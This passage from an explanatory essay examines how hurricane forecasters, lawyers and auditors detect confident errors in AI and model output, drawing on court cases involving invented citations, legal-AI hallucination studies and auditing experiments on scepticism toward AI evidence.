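Forecasters also learned to distrust a familiar model, the GFS, which performed exceptionally badly in 2025. Its average five-day track error in the Atlantic was 362 nautical miles, more than twice that of the official forecast. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October, it kept predicting a turn out to sea that never happened. Local 10 reports that forecasters noticed the model's poor performance early in the season and gave it less weight, while the AI models gave them a better alternative. This is a clear case of professionals rejecting confident errors, and they had both recent scores and competing forecasts to help them.

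Even so, hurricanes give forecasters limited practice. The Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 storms, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same error. The table's five-day Atlantic figures come from 59 forecasts. A fault that affects only an unusual kind of storm could take several seasons to show up, and by then the developers may have replaced the model.

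### What the forecaster still adds

Forecasters still seem to help when a storm strengthens very quickly. The Hurricane Center defines rapid intensification as a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's strongest winds within 24 hours. From 2023 to 2025, its forecasters predicted these episodes more successfully than the models they had at the time, even when false alarms counted against them. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model, so the result doesn't show that forecasters would beat it.

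Melissa is a more direct comparison, though it is only one storm. Five days before landfall, when Melissa had winds of just 40 knots, forecasters predicted that it would reach Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane. It arrived as a Category 5. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's output gave the forecasters the confidence to issue such unusually bold forecasts. They also departed from that output, and Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that their intensity errors were smaller than those of all the guidance up to four days ahead, while DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as or slightly better than theirs.

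Forecasters can also collect new evidence. In September 2025, the models predicted different paths for Tropical Storm Imelda, partly because Hurricane Humberto was so close to it. To collect more data for the models, the centre had an aircraft fly around both systems on the same flight for the first time. These observations were a more independent check than another model would have been, but the centre's track errors for Imelda were still large.

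Forecasters also make forecasts more consistent. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth with every run, while forecasters prefer to move the track gradually, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a forecast that keeps changing. DeepMind was more accurate overall for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its early predictions jumped about. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The centre accepts some loss of accuracy in return for steadiness, so part of DeepMind's lead may come from that choice. Nobody has shown how large that part is, and a program could also smooth a forecast.

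If guidance keeps improving, forecasters will have less reason to edit it every day. Novak (2017), in *Trends in the Evolving Role of the Forecaster*, calls the evidence on human-edited forecasts "decidedly mixed" and sees the profession moving towards intervening selectively and advising decision-makers. One suggestion at the forum that Stuart, Market and colleagues summarised was that forecasters, like airline pilots, should step in only at critical moments. That comparison is less reassuring because Casner's pilots had lost some of the mental skills that computers had taken over.

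Snellman asked whether an athlete could perform under pressure in a game without ever practising. Forecasters have an unusually easy way to practise, because they can write down their own prediction before they look at the computer forecast and compare both with the next day's weather.

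## Lawyers and judges faced with invented citations

A lawyer can find out within minutes whether an AI system has invented a case by looking it up in a legal database, so invented citations should be among the easiest confident errors for a professional to catch. Yet courts keep finding them in documents that qualified lawyers have signed, and in 2025 two American judges had to withdraw rulings that contained AI errors.

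### What lawyers learn about checking

Law students learn early to check citations. They look up each case, confirm that it says what they claim, and make sure no later decision has overruled it. Many also take part in mock hearings, where an opponent looks for weak points in their argument.

Lawyers have a legal duty to check their work once they practise in court. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The duty is the same if a colleague or a machine did the research.

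Lawyers get much poorer feedback on their legal judgement. A lawsuit can last for years, and a judge may decide it on a point that neither side thought important. The outcome may not reflect the strength of the arguments. Many lawsuits settle, and a lawyer who advised settling never finds out how a trial would have ended. Shanteau's review of expertise listed court judges among the experienced professionals who performed poorly.

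Looking up a citation requires little of that judgement, so when an invented case reaches a court, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked it up. A lawyer can doubt every citation in a brief and lose only the time it takes to check them. The overseers in the earlier arithmetic had to doubt selectively, because they spoiled every correct answer they rejected.

### A database of errors that somebody caught

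Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began a database of court decisions about material invented by AI in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed came from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Charlotin says coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information there is more accessible.

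*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. The pattern in Britain seems similar. The barrister Matthew Lee's separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), and a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) attributes most of that year's errors to people without legal qualifications, often in employment tribunals. These counts don't show how much legal training helps, because nobody knows how many documents each group writes with AI.

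Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or implied, that a party relied on invented material. It leaves out fake cases that a lawyer deletes before filing, and those that the lawyer, the opponent and the judge all miss. The database therefore can't show what share of AI errors lawyers catch, and a rise in the count could mean either more errors or more people looking for them.

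Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases. That is reasonable for the errors courts have identified, since courts receive millions of filings a year, but the identified errors are weak evidence of how many everyone missed.

### Copies of cases that never existed

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because, they said, their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

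The airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge named in a fake opinion.

The lawyers had obtained more evidence for the citations, but none of it was independent of the machine that had produced them. Newer search tools make this mistake easier. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, Google's AI summaries can describe a nonexistent case when given only its citation. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court after it appeared in an AI response to an internet search.

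Lawyers in the early incidents often told courts that they hadn't known AI could invent things, or that they had thought of it as a legal database like Westlaw (*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, 2026). Their experience may have misled them. After years of using databases, a lawyer expects a case on the screen to be real, even if it may be the wrong one for the argument. But a language model can write a citation without retrieving anything.

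### A special master who looked up the cases

Ignorance of AI is a weaker explanation for what happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute in which wrong citations got past lawyers at two firms in 2025. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who didn't know that AI had helped to write it and didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two cited authorities did not exist.

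The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed by the court as special master, an official who handles particular questions in a case. Wilner was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities it cited and looked them up to learn more, according to an order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Wilner couldn't confirm two of them and emailed the lawyers. They sent a new brief the same day without those two citations, but it still contained about six AI errors.

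Wilner did not learn that the lawyers had used AI until he ordered them to explain themselves. By then the invented material had nearly appeared in a judicial order. He rejected the briefs and told the two firms to pay $31,100.

The error was hard to catch without looking anything up, for two reasons. Both sides had filed their briefs at the same time, so the opposing lawyers had no turn to reply. Wilner also observed that the invented material was close to correct about the law. A fake case that states roughly the right rule gives little warning, even to an expert who is good at noticing when something doesn't fit. The error came to light because Wilner liked the argument enough to read further, which is an unreliable safeguard.

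### Two judges withdraw their rulings

Later in 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors. Judge Julien Neals's decision in New Jersey contained quotations that didn't exist, and Judge Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi mentioned parties and allegations unconnected to the case (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*, 2025).

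In a letter about the incident, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both judges said an early draft had gone out by mistake, without the usual review and citation checking. If so, the people who normally look for errors never saw the text that went out, and the incidents don't show that judges' staff are bad at finding AI errors.

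Defence lawyers wrote to Neals about the mistakes 22 days after the ruling. In Mississippi, the defendants asked for a correction and Wingate replaced the order within three days. The defendants were subject to that order, so they had a strong reason to read it closely.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. Staff can't print an invented case, so the printing rule should catch these even when the clerk is tired or trusts the AI. It protects less against real cases that don't support the point, because someone still has to read the printout.

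### The lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee

In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute about legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and points of law. The decisions it cited were real. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

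This lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, Brinsa adds. In November, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

Few lawyers can have had more reason than this one to know that AI makes things up, yet the lawyer did not open the cited decisions, even after the other side had said which passages were wrong. The correction addressed the part of the other side's complaint that was quickest to fix.

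In April, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent firms, filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a nonexistent case, according to Legal Cheek. The firm told the judge that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies and training requirements. Mukunda (2026) notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a second review inside the firm also failed. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors.

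The second review makes this case especially useful as evidence. Lawyers on both sides had access to the same authorities, and those at Boies Schiller caught errors that a reviewer at Sullivan & Cromwell had missed.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

Legal research companies have tried to stop AI from inventing cases by connecting it to their databases. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Some vendors said this avoided hallucinations (invented or false AI output).

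Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly said that a source supported a statement. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The best tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately, while Westlaw's answered 42 per cent accurately. The tools did better than GPT-4 alone but still made errors that took some legal knowledge to find. In one answer, Lexis+ AI relied on *Casey*, an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

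Those rates are for products from 2024 and are weak evidence of how today's perform. Distinguishing false information from false support is still useful because they require different kinds of checking.

| Error | Example | How a checker can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | The six decisions in *Mata* | Search a legal database |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | A passage in the *Lacey* brief | Search the decision for the words |
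| The case is real but does not support the claim | The descriptions left in the *Leiske* brief | Read the decision |
| The law is out of date | Lexis+ AI's use of *Casey* | Check later rulings and statutes |
| The argument harms the client | A needless concession | Understand the client's aims and the whole dispute |

A clerk with no legal training could find the first two kinds of error. Finding the others takes more and more legal skill, and the evidence that an answer is wrong becomes less clear. A link to a real decision can also discourage checking, because the answer looks as if someone has already checked it.

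More recent tests show that AI systems still make confident errors of the harder kinds. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer systems in early 2026 on 60 disputes under Indian contract law, adapted from real cases with the names removed. Each system had to give a verdict and rate its confidence from one to ten. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, was wrong with a confidence of at least nine in four disputes (6.7 per cent), Perplexity in nine (15 per cent) and Meta AI in 19 (31.7 per cent).

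All three systems did worst on ten disputes that turned mainly on a 2018 change in the law. ChatGPT got seven of those right, compared with all 20 questions on basic contract formation. The researchers suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the newer rule, but they couldn't look inside the systems to test this. They also told each system to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised its stated confidence.

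An outdated rule is difficult for a checker to catch because the cases behind it exist and may say exactly what the AI claims. A lawyer who learned the old rule and never heard of the change will find the answer familiar, so years of experience could make this error harder to notice.

### What experiments with law students show

Controlled experiments have mostly tested whether AI improves legal work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, which used GPT-4. GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did help, the weakest students gained most.

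A second trial came closer to measuring whether people notice errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had students complete legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that 127 students took part and that both AI tools improved work quality on four of the six assignments. The evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed.

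Students using o1-preview left 11 hallucinations in their finished work, and students using Vincent AI left three. These numbers are small for up to 762 assignments, but they include only the errors that remained after students had a chance to remove them. Nobody can calculate what share the students caught without knowing how many the AI systems produced. Vincent AI's number may be lower because it invented less, because its links made checking easier, or both.

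The newest trial, by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz at the University of Minnesota, followed about 100 students. Half of it tested whether early help from AI weakens understanding. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo explaining a legal rule from five sources, while the other group worked alone. Then, without AI, everyone answered questions about the rule and applied it to a new dispute. The students who had used AI understood the rule no worse, and they wrote better memos about the new dispute. This suggests that a single session of AI help doesn't erode students' skills, but the trial can't show what years of such help would do.

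In the last task, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with AI. Weaker memos tended to improve, but stronger ones sometimes got worse (Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*). The students with strong memos had already done the analysis themselves, so they were well placed to reject bad changes. If they accepted them anyway, they made the same mistake as the Milan radiologists who abandoned a correct reading to match a wrong recommendation.

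That interpretation needs some caution because nobody revised a memo without AI. A memo that gets an unusually high mark partly by luck will tend to get a lower one next time, with or without AI. The tight deadline may also have mattered, and the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are rushed or tired.

All three trials used students, so they can't show whether senior lawyers catch more errors than junior ones. Court records offer only anecdotes. An Australian King's Counsel, a senior barrister, apologised for citing nonexistent judgments in a murder case. Midwest Frontier AI mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing. Seniority doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will check citations. It could still make errors less likely, but these cases can't show whether it does, because errors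 that senior lawyers catch in a draft attract no attention.

### The opponent as a checker

Opposing lawyers or parties helped expose the errors in five of the six American incidents described here. The exception was *Lacey*, where the opponent had no turn to reply. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and the lawyers who file documents may well catch most AI errors before anyone else sees them. But the cases suggest that training alone can't explain who catches errors and that having an opponent matters, because the lawyers who missed the errors had much the same training as those who found them.

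A lawyer who gets a helpful precedent from an AI system wants it to be real and can only be disappointed by checking it, while the opposing lawyer wants it to be fake because exposing it discredits the whole brief. Adversarial training gives lawyers practice at attacking the other side's argument, but checking an AI draft requires them to attack their own.

The opponent still needs legal skill to catch errors, especially those further down the table. Boies Schiller had to know bankruptcy law to see that the motion misdescribed its authorities. A person without a lawyer who receives a brief full of fake cases may not know where to look them up. Catching errors therefore depends partly on individual skill, but lawyers seem to use that skill more reliably when they gain from finding a mistake.

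This protection covers only part of legal work. Nobody on the other side reads a lawyer's private advice to a client, and judges sometimes must decide urgent requests before hearing from the opponent. Opponents also have no reason to report errors that help them. If an AI draft gives up a good argument, the other side will probably keep quiet, and the client may never find out.

A law firm could ask a colleague to attack each draft as an opponent would, and give credit for every error found. An ordinary second reader may be less effective, because they also want the document finished and have good reason to assume that the first lawyer checked it. The Sullivan & Cromwell review shows that a second reader can fail, but no trial has compared the two arrangements.

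### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

When *Mata* made the news in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would keep lawyers from repeating the mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (May 2025), he called that hope naive. Charlotin's database grew from about 90 entries in spring 2025 to 1,333 a year later. Some of that growth came from Charlotin adding older cases to a new database and from more people using AI, but the early fines didn't end the practice.

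The number of recorded cases has fallen during 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. At that rate, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

But the latest figures will probably rise as older cases are added. Charlotin's total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Courts can also take a long time to rule, so a fall in rulings partly reflects what lawyers did many months earlier. The Delaware lawyer filed the faulty brief by January and was sanctioned in November.

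If the decline is real, sanctions may not be the main cause. According to Robert, Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Even a lawyer who never checks citations will cite fewer fake cases if the AI invents fewer. Meanwhile, AI use has continued to spread. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

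Penalties have become more serious in some courts. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and imposed costs of up to $10,000 over fictitious citations in three filings (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). But professional discipline doesn't apply to the people without lawyers who account for most of the database. The threat of punishment also seems not to have stopped some lawyers who had already been caught from repeating their mistakes. The *Lacey* and *Leiske* lawyers filed corrected briefs that still contained errors, and so did lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, whose new brief cited more fake cases (Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*). These lawyers knew that someone was now checking their work, so haste or a poor grasp of what had gone wrong explains the new errors better than a belief that nobody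 would notice.

Among the Indian law students whom John and colleagues surveyed, 81.6 per cent knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings, though 71.1 per cent had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their habit of checking at 4.2 out of five on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. Experiencing an error may teach people to check where a warning does not. It is equally possible that students who check more find more fakes. The survey relied on the students' own reports.

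Researchers could measure the effect of sanctions more directly by running an automated reference checker over a random sample of filings from before and after a court introduced tougher penalties. This would also count the fake cases that no opponent or judge had noticed. Charlotin has built such a checker, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools that compare citations with real court records.

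## Auditors and the duty of professional scepticism

Unlike lawyers, auditors have no opponent to challenge them, so they have to do the doubting themselves. They check whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Their professional standards require them to be sceptical. If a general habit of doubt protects people from confident errors, auditors should benefit most.

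### What the duty requires

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), defines professional scepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind and a critical assessment of audit evidence. The concept appears throughout auditing standards, and inspectors around the world often name a lack of scepticism as a root cause of poor audits, according to *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory* (Nolder and Kadous, 2018).

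In Mark Nelson's 2009 model of professional scepticism, an auditor's traits, knowledge and incentives affect how they read the evidence. That reading leads to a sceptical judgement, such as deciding that a figure looks wrong, which may then lead to a sceptical action, such as asking for more documents. An auditor can fail at either step, by not noticing that a figure is odd or by noticing and letting it go because a deadline is close.

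Kathy Hurtt's 2010 scale measures only the traits behind professional scepticism. People rate how far they agree with 30 statements about themselves, which cover six traits: a questioning mind, suspension of judgement, the search for knowledge, an understanding of other people's motives, self-esteem and autonomy.

After the PCAOB raised concerns about scepticism, some international firms began using the scale in training. They told junior staff their scores and urged the low scorers to be more sceptical. In *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested these two steps separately. Participants filled in the scale and, a week later, examined two simulated cases in which a customer's reply did not match the company's record of what the customer owed.

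Participants who learned their scores checked more, but their judgements were no more accurate. A simple prompt to be more sceptical improved accuracy without adding to the work. The scores did not predict who behaved sceptically, and other research has found no strong, consistent link either. A firm that used scores on the scale to choose who reviews AI output would therefore have little reason to expect better reviewers.

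The prompt's success is some evidence that general doubt helps. But the participants could already see a mismatch and only had to decide how seriously to take it. A confident AI error may come without a visible mismatch.

### What auditors learn from experience

Shanteau listed auditors among both the good performers and the poor ones, and the feedback they get helps explain why. To check receivables, the money customers owe, an auditor can write to the customers or see whether they later paid. The answer usually arrives within weeks and comes from outside the company.

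Fraud is much harder to learn about. Most accounts contain no material fraud, so an auditor may work for years without knowingly meeting one. Those who commit fraud also try to make the evidence look normal. A fraud the auditor misses may never surface, or may surface years later, when the auditor has moved to another client. An auditor who has signed off 50 sets of accounts without a scandal can't tell how many were sound.

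A bank has to estimate how much of its lending will never be repaid, and its auditor may have no objectively correct answer to compare the estimate with. According to *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of a study of AI advice, auditors cope by concentrating on the parts they can verify. They may confirm each input on a checklist without asking whether the whole estimate makes sense. The study cites research by Griffith and colleagues, who found that this approach makes auditors more likely to overlook or explain away conflicting evidence.

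Auditors get some of the missing feedback from inspections. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and reports how many of the audits it examined had serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence. Such an audit may still have reached the right conclusion, so auditors learn from an inspection how well they did the work, but not whether they missed a fraud.

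Inspection results for the four largest audit firms have improved sharply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At Ernst & Young (EY), the rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years. The post argues that this improvement is too good to be true and that the regulator may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget and staff.

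The post acknowledges that this is speculation, since the inspection process is confidential. EY credits simpler, more standardised audits and investment in training. But if inspectors have become lenient, auditors are now learning that weak work is good, which is worse for their judgement than getting no feedback.

### Marked down for checking

Auditors get much faster feedback from their supervisors, but they can learn the wrong lesson from it. In 2016, Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart reported an experiment on what they called the outcome effect, in which supervisors judge an auditor's extra checking by what it finds, even when the reasons for checking were equally good. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated the experiment with 89 audit seniors from two large international firms, all of whom had evaluated junior staff before.

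The seniors read about Sam, a junior auditor checking the revenue of a manufacturer's sporting goods division. The division's revenue had grown by about 7 per cent while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about a fifth. Sam investigated, which took the work over budget, and discovered that the division had moved some operations overseas. In one version of the story, the move fully explained the mismatch, while in the other, the overseas operation was recording revenue too early, so the accounts were wrong.

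Sam had the same evidence and behaved just as sceptically in both versions. The seniors rated Sam's performance on a scale from −5 (below expectations) through 0 (met expectations) to +5 (above expectations).

| Experiment | Seniors | Average rating when Sam found nothing wrong | Average rating when Sam found a misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2016 | 96 | 1.69 | 3.18 |
| Repeat, 2019 | 89 | 1.65 | 3.26 |

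The researchers' word "penalised" is a little strong, because Sam still scored above zero after finding nothing. But Sam's reward was much smaller, and the difference depended on something Sam could not have known before checking.

Suppose that one warning sign in ten points to a misstatement. An auditor who investigates all ten properly will go over budget each time and get the better rating only once. An auditor who ignores all ten will finish on time and miss one misstatement, which nobody may ever discover. The experiment did not include a version of Sam who ignored the warning, so it can't show which auditor would be rated higher overall. It does show that justified checking is rated lower when it finds nothing, which is the usual result.

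The effect has been hard to remove. In the original experiment, it persisted when Sam consulted the supervisor along the way and when the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, strongly supported the auditors. In the repeat, some seniors saw a note in the budget file explaining why Sam had done the extra work. They were more likely to call the overrun a normal cost of the audit, but they did not rate Sam any differently.

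In three experiments reported in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that rewarding auditors for justified checking that turned up nothing could make them less sceptical on the next task. According to the researchers' explanation in NC State's *Encouraging skepticism in auditors* (2021), auditors saw the reward as unexpected luck and became cautious about losing what they had gained. When a supervisor gave such rewards consistently, auditors became more sceptical. Snellman's weekly table of forecasters also rewarded people consistently, but only for results.

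These incentives also apply when the warning comes from software. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that practising auditors applied less professional scepticism to warning signs identified by a data tool when the tool had a higher rate of false alarms. That is partly sensible, since a warning from such a tool is less likely to point to a real problem. But if a firm sets its software to flag everything to avoid missing anything, its auditors may follow up less.

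Who built the tool also seems to matter. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which 173 audit practitioners saw the results of a data test that contained a possible sign of fraud. Of those told they had developed the test themselves, 54 per cent said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Only 26 per cent did so when they had inherited it from someone else.

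A memo explaining how the inherited test had been built raised the figure to 34 per cent. If the three groups were about equal in size, the memo changed the response of about five people, which could easily be chance, though the press release calls the result substantially better. The larger gap is more convincing, and it is discouraging for AI oversight because hardly any auditor will have built the AI system whose output they review.

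### When an AI system contradicts the client

Auditing differs from the professions described so far, in which the human looks for evidence against the machine's answer. In an audit, the machine's output is often evidence against the client's claims, so an auditor who doubts the output may end up believing the client.

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found that this happens. The design and figures given here come from the early version of their study. The researchers asked 170 audit seniors from the four largest firms to imagine auditing a bank whose estimate of its loan losses looked too low. In the scenario, the auditors' own firm had calculated that the low estimate would overstate the bank's earnings by $28 million.

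The disagreement was about property prices. The audit firm had used three price indices to update the value of the property behind the loans. The bank had used only the two that gave the highest values, which made its losses look smaller. Its managers were confident in their method and preferred not to change anything. The seniors then said how large an adjustment they would propose.

The researchers told half the seniors that their firm's figures came from its human valuation specialists, and the other half that they came from its AI system. The reports were otherwise identical. The researchers also varied whether the bank had reached its own figures by applying market data uniformly or by relying on its loan officers' judgement.

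| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Average adjustment when the bank applied market data uniformly | Average adjustment when the bank relied on staff judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.81 million | $22.13 million |
| AI system | $11.20 million | $19.94 million |

When the bank's method looked systematic, seniors who had the AI's evidence proposed 40 per cent of the full correction, while those who had the same evidence from people proposed 71 per cent. The source of the evidence made no significant difference when the bank relied on its staff's judgement.

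The systematic method was no more trustworthy, since the bank could shift every property value at once by leaving out one index, and had done so. But the method looked orderly, and Kahneman and Klein had warned that people trust information too much when it fits neatly together. The seniors were apparently sceptical of the unfamiliar machine but accepted the orderly estimate.

This is under-reliance, at least compared with how the seniors treated people. How much harm it would do in practice is less clear. The AI was never wrong in the experiment, so we can't tell whether the same reluctance would protect auditors from an AI's mistakes. The researchers also excluded 29 people who had misremembered details of the case. With all 199 participants included, the evidence that the effect depended on the bank's method was no longer statistically significant. Only 4 per cent of the seniors had ever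 worked with AI on an audit. Auditors who use it every day may have lost that reluctance, or may even rely on AI too much.

Some of auditors' reluctance to accept AI advice may have little to do with its quality. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), most of the highly experienced auditors ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. Firms now praise the skills these auditors feel least sure of. Moone (2026), in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, reports that auditors accept such advice more readily after an exercise that affirms their worth. If so, some apparent professional scepticism is wounded pride, which responds to reassurance rather than to evidence about the tool.

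Commerford and Jenny Ulla studied how people respond to algorithms that adapt to new data and to ones that stay fixed. They found that a firm's description of this feature also influences how much people rely on the output (summarised in Gies College of Business, 2025). Such a description is a weak reason to believe or disbelieve a particular figure.

### Auditors and generative AI

Auditors now use generative AI, but little public information exists about how they use it. Larger US firms told the PCAOB that staff could use it for administrative documents and first drafts of memos and presentations, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI*.

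Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants errors in generative AI output and counts how many of them auditors catch, though such experiments exist for radiologists. The closest work is a proposal by Holmstrom and Peters, *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, for two experiments testing whether automating part of the work makes auditors less motivated and their later judgements worse. It contains predictions but no results.

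The available results concern how much AI helps. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes a study in which novices using generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors using it did best. Expertise therefore still helped, but counting relevant risks doesn't show whether anyone removed irrelevant ones or noticed a risk the AI had left out.

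An informal test by the accountancy body ICAEW shows the kind of error an auditor would have to catch. In *Testing Gen AI platforms*, from September 2025, three AI tools assessed the risk in a company's accounts. One rated the risk as low, partly by saying the company had no significant history of misstatements, although it had been given no information about past misstatements. It also overlooked the company's new finance director and high turnover of finance staff, both of which can be signs of weak controls, and treated a long relationship with the auditor as reassuring in itself.

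Today's models are much stronger, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens now. The error is still useful to study because nothing in the polished report looked wrong. To catch it, a reader would need to know that a new finance director matters and then notice that the report drew no conclusion from the appointment, and general suspicion would not have helped with either.

Some direct evidence suggests that doing audit work helps people check it. In an experiment for a University of Alabama dissertation, Carrasco (2016) asked junior auditors to review working papers containing planted errors. Those who had first prepared basic audit work themselves found more of the mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. The work under review came from people rather than AI, and the finding covers mechanical errors, not faulty reasoning. Still, it supports the idea that skill at a task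 carries over to checking it, at least when the two are this closely related. It also gives firms a reason to worry about handing the basic work to AI, since juniors would then start out reviewing work they had never done.

### Invented references outside the audit

The same firms also sell consulting, where auditing standards don't apply. In 2025, Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government for a report that contained invented references. An outside academic found the errors after the firm had delivered the report. A year later, Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* reported that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had examined 27 citations in a 2025 report by EY Canada. Sixteen referred to sources that did not exist, and the sources for another four might not exist online.

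These reports show that a firm can employ thousands of people with a duty of professional scepticism and still publish references that nobody looked up. They don't show that auditors are bad at catching AI errors, because the reports weren't audits and other staff may have written them. As with the lawyers' fake cases, finding the errors required searching for the sources rather than having a sceptical temperament. The outsiders did that search, which also gave GPTZero a way to promote its product.

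### Doubt and knowledge of the tool

*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, says reviewers should combine scepticism with knowledge of the main ways a particular tool goes wrong in a particular use. For example, if a tool tends to sound confident when it is mistaken, the firm should tell its staff. Reviewers should also know about automation bias, and may need to form their own view of some or all of the answer to compare with the AI's.

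Needless doubt in an audit, as with a lawyer's citations, mostly wastes time, and audit supervisors object to that. An auditor who doubts everything equally will soon run out of budget. Knowing that a tool often drops exceptions from long contracts lets the auditor read those clauses and leave the rest.

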